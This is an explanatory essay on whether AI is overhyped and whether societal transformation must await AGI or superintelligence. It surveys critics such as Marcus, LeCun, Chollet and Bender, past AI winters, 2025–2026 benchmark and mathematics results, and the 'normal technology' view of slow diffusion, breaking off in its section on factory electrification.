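# AI hype, its critics, and the claim that transformation must wait for AGI or superintelligence

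## What the two claims are and what their terms mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do tasks that people do by thinking. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, most public argument about AI has been about large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network trained to predict text. Developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that succeed at a task. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on LLMs.

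People who doubt the larger expectations for AI tend to make one of two claims. Some say that companies and commentators overstate its progress. Others accept the progress but don't expect AI to transform society until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most or all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, which would be far better than the best people at virtually all of them. A person can hold either claim without the other.

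### What "overhyped" can mean

Part of the confusion comes from the phrase "AI is overhyped", which covers three different complaints:

- The systems are less able than people claim. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, quotes, says that AI still needs supervision and cannot do a single job from 2022 from end to end.
- The effects will be smaller or slower than people claim. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, hold that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Such a technology finds uses across the whole economy and prompts many further inventions, but earlier ones took decades to change how people live.
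- Sellers exaggerate. Elon Musk promised in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars on the road within a year. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists this among several forecasts for 2020 that failed.

Each complaint needs its own evidence. An AI system that proves a hard theorem is evidence against the view that AI is weak, but it has almost no bearing on how soon insurers or hospitals will reorganise their work. Flat economic growth is evidence about AI's effects, but only weak evidence about its ability. Sellers can also exaggerate a product that works.

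In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the writer Dan Williams (2026) divides the boldest set of forecasts, which he calls the superintelligence perspective, into three: AI systems will soon automate most AI research and so speed up their own improvement, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world shortly after it arrives. Each forecast combines a direction of change with a speed and a scale. Williams is broadly sympathetic to the skeptics, but he thinks their strongest arguments apply only to the speed and scale. A skeptic who disputes only those may call AI overhyped and still expect very large changes eventually.

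The threshold claim, that AI will not transform society until it reaches AGI or superintelligence, is a fourth claim, and enthusiasts hold it as well as skeptics. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, describes himself in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* as "moderately bearish in the short term, and explosively bullish in the long term" (Patel, 2025). Some people explain the modest use of AI in firms by slow diffusion, the time a technology takes to spread from invention through products to changed ways of working. Patel calls this explanation "cope for missing capabilities". He expects real AGI in a decade or two and thinks people underrate it because they do not picture billions of human-like intelligences that can copy and merge what they learn. Six months earlier, in a post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he had rejected the idea that, even if all AI progress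 stopped, today's systems would change the economy more than the internet did.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, holds a similar pair of views. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis says AI is both overhyped and underhyped*, he considers current models "hyped too much" and the long-term potential of AGI underestimated. In another interview, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, he described AGI as "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed".

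Taken strictly, Hassabis's forecast is that AGI would be enough to transform society, whereas the threshold claim is that nothing less would be enough. Someone could agree with him and still think that a much narrower system could bring about one industrial revolution, even if not ten. Speakers on both sides easily confuse the two claims.

Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), explicitly rejected the threshold. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) called recent progress rapid and impressive, and allowed that AI could transform society while lacking many human abilities. With his view included, all four combinations have a defender.

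| Is AI overhyped today? | Does transformation wait for AGI or superintelligence? | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in its abilities | Yes | Patel |
| Yes, in the size and speed of its effects | No | Narayanan and Kapoor, as Thompson presents them |
| No | Yes | Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario "AI 2027", whom Williams places in the superintelligence camp |
| No | No | Karnofsky, in 2016 |

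Kokotajlo is the least certain fit of the four. People who hold the superintelligence perspective expect the great transformation to come after superintelligence, but they can still accept that large changes could happen earlier.

### Where the terms come from

The oldest source of confusion is the term "strong AI". Many people now use it as a synonym for AGI, but the philosopher John Searle defined it differently in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He used it for the thesis that a computer with the right program literally understands and has other mental states, and that the program therefore explains human cognition. He used "weak AI" for the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind.

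Searle argued against strong AI with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, and he matches them only by shape. People outside call the batches a story and a set of questions, and they cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Searle reasoned that a computer running the same program has nothing the man lacks, so running a program cannot be sufficient for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese even if the man does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors, and he still would not understand Chinese.

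Searle's argument assumes that the machine performs perfectly, so whether or not it is sound, it puts no limit on how much AI could change employment or science. It supports neither of the two claims unless AGI is defined as requiring understanding.

The idea of a machine beyond human ability has a separate history. The mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, also dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make. This loop is now called recursive self-improvement. In 2014 the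 philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence, in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, as an intellect that thinks far better than people do in "virtually all domains of interest". His definition sets a level of ability without specifying how an intellect might reach it.

AGI is a lower level of capability than superintelligence, roughly that of a human. The working definition above is enough for now, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows that the same system can count as AGI under one definition and not under another. Researchers mostly track progress towards AGI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Lately they have also used time horizons, which measure how long a task a system can complete at a stated success rate, based on the time the task takes a skilled human.

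All these terms describe a machine. Karnofsky wanted one that described a consequence. Open Philanthropy was choosing where to give money, and it judged a cause by how many people it affects and how deeply. Whether an AI system would have consciousness or emotions did not matter for that purpose. He therefore defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that precipitates a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a more significant one. Because this leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed version, which any one of three things would satisfy:

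- AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems that could perform, unaided and at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs in the world or more than half of all wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology centred on AI that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

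Karnofsky gave two reasons for not simply using the term "AGI". First, a narrower system might carry different risks and benefits from a superintelligence and still deserve attention. Second, his estimate of timing depended on there being many routes to transformation, some of which copy few functions of the human brain. One of his examples is a system that fails at many tasks but can read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments, and that speeds up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

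Defining "transformative" by an AI system's effects, separately from its abilities, makes the threshold claim an empirical one. If "transformative" meant "as able as a person", the claim would be true by definition. The separation is incomplete because two of the three conditions in the detailed version of Karnofsky's definition concern what systems could do. A system could meet the condition about jobs, for example, before any employer had bought it. Karnofsky noted that neither version of his definition strictly implies the other.

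### Booms and disappointments before 2020

Skeptics often point out that AI researchers have promised human-level machines before. The best-known case is from Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who forecast that machines would be capable within twenty years of "doing any work that a man can do". The forecast is often dated to 1965, but Mitchell and Muehlhauser (2016) both trace it to lectures that Simon published in 1960. Muehlhauser consulted the original texts for *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for Open Philanthropy.

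Simon's forecast was about what would be technologically possible. In the next sentence he turned to economics, where he expected people to keep their greatest comparative advantage in manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face services. He was badly wrong about machines' abilities, but he distinguished what machines can do from what work they will take over. Later writers who quote him tend to omit this distinction.

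Other forecasts of the period were just as bold. Good guessed in 1962 that the explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for the ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, which he vehemently denied having said. But opinion in the field was divided. Muehlhauser reports that in a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years and 42% thought it would take more than 50.

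A single quotation is a poor guide even to one person's opinion. Mitchell quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, saying in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to the robot of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser counts Shannon among the skeptics and quotes him from a panel discussion that same year, where he said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer.

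The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole AI programme in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation that compared AI to alchemy. He mocked the assumption that every working program is a step towards intelligence, and his brother Stuart likened it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards the moon. Muehlhauser had expected the report to be weak but judged it largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, similarly concluded that the experts who founded the field should, by any reasonable measure, have predicted better than an outsider, but did worse. However, Dreyfus's correct criticisms concerned the methods of the 1960s. He often wrote "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with hand-written symbolic rules, and being right about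 those rules does not automatically make him right about neural networks that learn from data.

Governments cut funding for AI research after disappointing results. In 1966 an American advisory committee found no prospect of useful machine translation of general scientific text, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In 1973 James Lighthill's report to the British government was so negative that Britain ended support for AI research in all but two universities. The US defence research agency DARPA also cut its AI funding at about the same time. Historians disagree about when this first "AI winter" began and how deep it was. According to *A brief history of AI* (2021), the major cuts came in the late 1960s and the winter lasted until the 1980s, but the AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

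The next boom was in expert systems, programs that apply rules written down by human specialists. One of them, R1, configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, then shrank because the programs failed in situations their rules did not cover. Drew McDermott had warned of an "AI Winter" at a panel in 1984, and one arrived about five years later. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

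Before the first bust, in the 1960s, leading researchers were wrong about human-level machines. Before the second, in the 1980s, investors were wrong about the market for narrow products, on Muehlhauser's reading, and few experts were forecasting human-level AI at all. Karnofsky concluded that the record includes at least one real false alarm, but that it adds little to the ordinary reasons for discounting people who are enthusiastic about their own field. In their database of 95 dated predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could not distinguish experts' forecasts from those of non-experts or from past failures. Both groups most often put AI 15 to 25 years away. This is a good reason to distrust anyone's date for AI, but a weaker reason to expect a third winter, since two busts are a very small sample.

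### Mitchell's four fallacies

In 2021, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, attributed the recurring overconfidence about AI to four fallacies. She also thought another downturn was likely. None had come by November 2026, when Williams described AI companies as having built perhaps the fastest-growing industry in history. Mitchell's explanation has to be judged separately from her forecast.

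One mistake is to place narrow and general intelligence on a single continuum, which Dreyfus also complained about. Commentators hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 in turn as first steps towards general intelligence.

Another is to assume that what is easy for people is easy for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers reach adult level at checkers far sooner than they match a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People are largely unaware of how much work seeing and moving involve, so they misjudge what remains to be done. Mitchell listed holding a conversation among the things that are hard for machines. ChatGPT appeared the following year, so the list can change quickly even if the general pattern holds.

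The term "wishful mnemonic" comes from McDermott, who complained in 1976 that programmers would name a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then believe that it understood. He suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether they could still convince anyone of that. Mitchell extends the point to benchmarks. By 2021 machines had beaten the human scores on tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and journalists wrote headlines saying that computers read better than people. But on many such tests, a system can score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the data, without having the skill the test is named after.

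The last of the four is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. Mitchell draws on research in embodied cognition, which ties thought to perception, action and emotion, and she doubts that anyone can separate pure reasoning from these. This is the most contestable item on her list and the most directly relevant to the threshold claim. If she is right, a text-trained system without a body may never match people in every area. It could still meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, which requires only enough ability, in enough places, to change the world on that scale.

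## The view that language models are not on the way to general intelligence

Mitchell's doubt about minds without bodies is one of several reasons to think LLMs will never become AGI, however good they get at particular tasks. The most frequently cited arguments come from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist; Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta; François Chollet; and the linguist Emily Bender with her co-authors. These critics predict different failures, so the results of 2025 and 2026 affect each argument differently.

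### Four arguments

Marcus argues that neural networks do well on problems like those in their training data and badly on ones that differ in important ways. His 2024 essay *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* loosely compared an LLM to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so is no help with 13 × 14. He allowed that LLMs generalise to a modest degree, but noted that they multiplied four-digit numbers much better than six-digit ones. *Math is hard* (Marcus, 2023) discussed a model trained on 50 million arithmetic records that still made mistakes no calculator would make.

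Marcus takes a similar view of hallucinations, the fluent false statements that LLMs produce, and believes that LLMs can never become reliable by themselves. He proposes combining neural networks with symbol manipulation, the older tradition in which programs apply explicit rules to explicit facts. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he says he has argued for this combination, called neurosymbolic AI, for thirty years.

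LeCun's best-known argument concerns length. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. In a talk at New York University in March 2023, LeCun supposed that every token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, with no way back. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

(1 − e)^n

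If each token independently has a 0.01% chance of making an answer wrong, a 10,000-token answer has a 0.9999^10,000 chance of being correct, or about 37%. If the error rate is ten times higher, the chance falls to about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded that fixing this would require a major redesign.

The weak point of LeCun's formula is its assumption that errors are permanent. If the model, or a program attached to it, repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate drops to 0.000001 and the chance of a correct 10,000-token answer rises to 99%. The formula is right about an unchecked sequence in which every token matters. How far it applies to a real system depends on how well that system finds its own mistakes.

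LeCun also compares how much data children and LLMs learn from. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some fifty times the amount of text that developers had used to train the largest LLMs. He multiplied 16,000 waking hours by two million optic nerve fibres carrying about ten bytes a second each. Text omits most of what a child learns about how objects behave, so he thinks that training on text alone cannot produce a model of the physical world, which a system needs to plan actions in it.

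Chollet objects to measuring progress in AI by skill at particular tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he pointed out that a developer can raise a system's skill at any fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, so we cannot tell from a high score whether the system could have learned something else. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. A system is more intelligent if it needs less built-in knowledge and less experience to become good at unfamiliar tasks.

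He published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the test-taker needs only basic prior knowledge, such as how to count and what an object is.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) is mostly about the problems with large models, including energy use and biased training text. It also describes a language model as a system that stitches word sequences together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". An earlier paper by Bender and Alexander Koller, *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), explains the reasoning behind that phrase. It defines meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which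 usually concerns something outside language, but text contains only the words.

Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islanders, learns the patterns in their messages and starts answering in place of one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander reports an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words with actual bears or sticks.

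The man in Searle's Chinese room answers perfectly without understanding Chinese, but Bender and Koller expect a language model's lack of meaning to show in its behaviour. They asked GPT-2, an LLM from 2019, to complete the sum "three plus five". It failed, and they argued that the task was beyond any pure language model. That forecast did not last, and by 2024 Marcus was complaining about six-digit multiplication, a much harder task. Bender and Koller could reply that recent systems are no longer pure language models, because developers also train them on images and human ratings.

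### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, gave the critics experimental support. The researchers tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers past each other, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and rearranging blocks. A simulator checked every move.

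On the easiest versions, ordinary LLMs did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on harder versions, but beyond a certain puzzle size the accuracy of both fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, even though they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution algorithm for Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

Alex Lawsen answered in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which began partly as a joke and lists an AI model as an author. He had three objections:

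- Solving Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves. With 15 disks that is 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out within their output limits.
- The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple's team had scored the models as failing it.
- When he asked for a short program that would print the moves, models did well with 15 disks.

The objection about the river puzzle is right. The output limit explains the failures at 15 disks, but the models also mostly failed at eight disks, which take only 255 moves. Lawsen's last point is the most informative. A model that can write the program has found the general rule, so it lacks only the ability to carry out hundreds of steps by itself without a slip, which is roughly what LeCun's formula predicts. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus still calls the Apple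 paper "unfairly maligned", and his main conclusion from it was that LLMs are no substitute for conventional algorithms. The experiment supports that conclusion, but it gives much less support to the idea that LLMs cannot work out how to solve unfamiliar problems.

### The benchmark scores

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs Chollet's tests, has replaced the original puzzles twice. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses harder grids, and at least two people had solved each one. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. Epoch AI, a research institute, runs FrontierMath, whose Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics problems.

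| Benchmark | Early score | Later scores |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0%, GPT-3 (2020) | 75.7%, a preview of OpenAI's o3 (December 2024); 98%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Low single digits | 77%, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.2%, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026); 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (July 2025) | About 5% | 31%, GPT-5.2 Pro (January 2026); 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |

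The ARC Prize Foundation checked the recent ARC scores itself, on tasks it does not publish. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also gives a score of 99.9% for Astra with a different harness, the software that passes a model its inputs and carries out its actions. That harness used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, and the foundation treats Astra's other score, 62.7%, as the comparable one. It does not claim that either score makes Astra an AGI.

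The history of FrontierMath scores needs more caution. Epoch corrected the benchmark in June 2026, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43, so the earliest and latest scores come from different sets of problems. OpenAI also commissioned the benchmark and had access to many of the original problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reported that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

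These results weaken Chollet's puzzles as a test more than they weaken his argument. Developers had five years to train on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1, so by his standard a high score there is weak evidence of intelligence. He nevertheless called o3's jump in 2024 a genuine breakthrough. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 are harder to dismiss, because the format was new and the best score rose from under 1% to over 60% in less than six months. Either the newer models learn unfamiliar games much faster, or developers saw the format and trained on similar games. The scores don't show which happened, and only faster learning would count as greater intelligence in Chollet's sense.

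Testing models on a new format the day it is released would be fairer, and the best models have scored close to zero on such tests. But the designers pick tasks that current models fail, which partly explains the low scores. Systems took about five years to pass 75% on ARC-AGI-1 but eleven months on ARC-AGI-2. This faster progress is some evidence against the view that LLMs only get good at what they have already seen, though it is compatible with Chollet's view that people learn new things from far less experience.

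### The mathematics of 2026

In January 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, thought AI systems worked at about the level of contest problems. Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, considers that view obsolete by May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Litt checked the proof at OpenAI's request.

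The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an early skeptical response, argued that OpenAI had run no controls. A mathematician soon got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, already on sale, to reproduce the result, so the advance could have come from trying many problems and prompting well. This is a fair objection to calling the proof a sudden jump in ability, but the reproduction also means existing models were more capable than most of their users realised.

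Most of the later results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof against logical rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that it is an older, completely literal kind of software, unlike a statistical model. A proof that passes is almost certainly valid, but someone still has to confirm that the theorem in the code is the intended one.

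On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI proved statements C and D of the official problem by showing that a smooth fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity in finite time. Because these statements allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, proving them does not settle whether a flow can break down without one.

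According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison (2026), the agents, copies of an unreleased model working in parallel, reached the solution after about 88 hours and some 130 billion output tokens. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. LeCun's formula does not apply here because thousands of agents can try different approaches, and a failure in one need not ruin the others. If the formula did apply to those tokens as a single chain, even a 37% chance of success would require no more than one fatal error per 130 billion tokens, and no model is that accurate.

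The Lean proof is public and anyone can run it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge compared it with the accompanying paper and found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. So there is good evidence that the theorem is true, but the written explanation needs separate checking.

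How independently the system worked is also uncertain. OpenAI began its work after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on related questions for almost a year, partly using OpenAI's products. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw their work, but it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their sessions helped improve its models.

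OpenAI released 706 more results at once in October. Later that month it announced that a model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of another Millennium problem. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so outsiders have not been able to check it.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeros of a function closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Mathematicians had long considered it the most important open problem in their field. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to resolve it but had found a related result. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, written in 17 million lines of Lean code, that he had developed with Claude.

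The Lean community and the volunteers behind Mathlib, its library of formalised mathematics, certified the proof the next day. Their statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) prints in full, describes four checks:

- The hypothesis appears in the code exactly as in Mathlib, where experts had already reviewed the wording.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
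- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says the method also proves a generalised form of the hypothesis, but the joint certificate covers only the original. The Clay Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance before it considers a prize. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines.

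None of these checks can show who had the ideas. The main evidence for that is Alpöge's own account, which Zvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says that he chose the direction, which was to combine two ideas from a simpler setting in an argument descended from a known one for an analogous problem, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He also admits that he has not mastered all the mathematics.

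### What the skeptics' reply rescues

Marcus counts much of this as vindication. In July 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did better when they could run code, which is symbol manipulation. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result amazing but attributes it to extensive human guidance, Lean, and Mathlib's two million lines of formalised mathematics. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods relying on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and compares the proof to Deep Blue's win at chess, which led to little else.

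Some of his claims hold up. People trust the new results because a rule-based checker verified them, and they would be right to distrust a 17-million-line argument from an LLM alone. Training also probably works best where a program can check whether an answer is correct.

The reply is weaker as an account of how the systems find proofs, because a checker can reject a bad proof but does not propose a good one. In August an internal version of Astra solved ten open problems. According to OpenAI's description, which Zvi reproduces in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the arguments came first and the Lean versions afterwards. The Navier–Stokes work followed the same order. Those agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet, according to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, so symbolic tools may have helped them too.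 In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained with good reason that OpenAI had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. Until OpenAI discloses them, outsiders cannot tell how much the tools contributed.

His point about human guidance fits the Riemann proof much better than the Navier–Stokes one, for which OpenAI describes thousands of agents working for days without a mathematician directing the argument. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use to write software and draft letters.

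The view that language models are lookup tables is the hardest to defend, since no table contained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Critics could still say that the systems recombine familiar techniques. The Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), says roughly this about OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, which used many ideas that people had toyed with. At first glance, though, he found the proof of the full hypothesis completely different. Even if the systems do recombine known ideas, that does not imply a low ceiling on their abilities, because much human mathematics is done the same way.

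If every LLM with a code tool counts as neurosymbolic, Marcus is right that a bare LLM is not enough. But nearly every leading AI company now sells LLMs with tools attached, so his thesis no longer gives a reason to expect those products to stall. LeCun's formula does not give one either, if adding a checker counts as the major redesign he asked for.

Mathematics can do least to settle Bender's argument, because a Lean proof is pure form and the kernel can check it without any understanding of the mathematics. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish a logically valid proof from an intelligible one that mathematicians can understand and use, and they argue that an answer without an intelligible proof does not really solve a problem. Their standard concerns what people gain from a proof, so it leaves open whether the system that wrote it understood anything.

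LeCun's argument about the physical world remains largely unanswered. After Elon Musk said that the Riemann proof showed superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied, in a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), that there is still no car that can drive itself anywhere in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Other users objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and that driverless taxis already carry passengers. The first objection is close to LeCun's own point that children learn from the world long before anyone teaches them to drive. The taxis are evidence against his pessimism about driving, but they learn from cameras and other sensors, so they do not show that a system can learn the same things from text.

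## The view that AI is a normal technology and will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who compare AI to electricity, expect AI's large effects to take decades because people must first build products, learn to use them and reorganise their work. They think better models will do little to speed this up. Their argument, unlike Marcus's or LeCun's, doesn't depend on a limit of language models, so they could accept every proof and benchmark score of 2026 and keep their forecast. They set out the argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

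Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, though many readers took "normal" to mean unimportant. They contrast normal technologies with the idea of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species. They argue that AI is a tool now, that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, and that people should treat it as one. In Persuasion's 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI would transform cognitive work as earlier technologies had transformed mechanical work, but over decades. He denies being a skeptic. His forecast is skeptical compared with what Silicon Valley expects, but he and Kapoor place their expectations for jobs towards the more aggressive end of what economists predict.

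### Four stages with four speeds

The argument divides the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as LLMs. Innovation turns the methods into products. In early adoption, individuals learn to use the products, and in adaptation, organisations and laws change to suit them. Electricity went through similar stages. Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, takes his AI examples from programming.

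| Stage | AI in programming | Electricity in factories |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | LLMs | The principles of electromagnetism |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Practical generators and motors |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | An electric motor in place of the steam engine |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | A motor on every machine, in a redesigned factory |

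Different obstacles slow each stage. A model can do well on a test and still be too unreliable to sell as a product. In medicine and other high-stakes fields, safety concerns then slow the product's uptake. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, discuss an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors reported using AI. Much of that use was for routine jobs such as transcribing dictated notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing more work to AI. The survey figures are too old to show what doctors do in 2026, but the legal constraints apply whichever model a doctor uses.

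Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires many parties to change together. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a process that were not holding it back, since earlier software already delivered many of the easy gains. For example, if AI makes half the work in a process ten times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the process becomes only 1.8 times faster. Even if the first half took no time, the process would be only twice as fast. To gain more, a firm has to change the other half, which may consist of court dates, clinical trials or meetings.

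### How factories adopted electricity

The standard historical example of slow adoption is the electric motor. Companies began selling electric power in 1882, and engineers had most of the basic technology by the early 1890s. But according to Inc42's *AI And Electricity*, electricity supplied only 5% of power in 1900, 53% in 1920 and 78% in 1930. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of manufacturers in North Carolina, gives a similar figure of 80% of manufacturing power by 1930.

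*On the Dynamo and Email* summarises a paper by the economist Paul David on the delay. Around 1900, most factories had a huge central steam engine that turned overhead shafts, which drove the machines. When owners first bought electric motors, they often used one to turn the same shafts, an arrangement known as group drive. The factory kept its layout, and productivity hardly changed.

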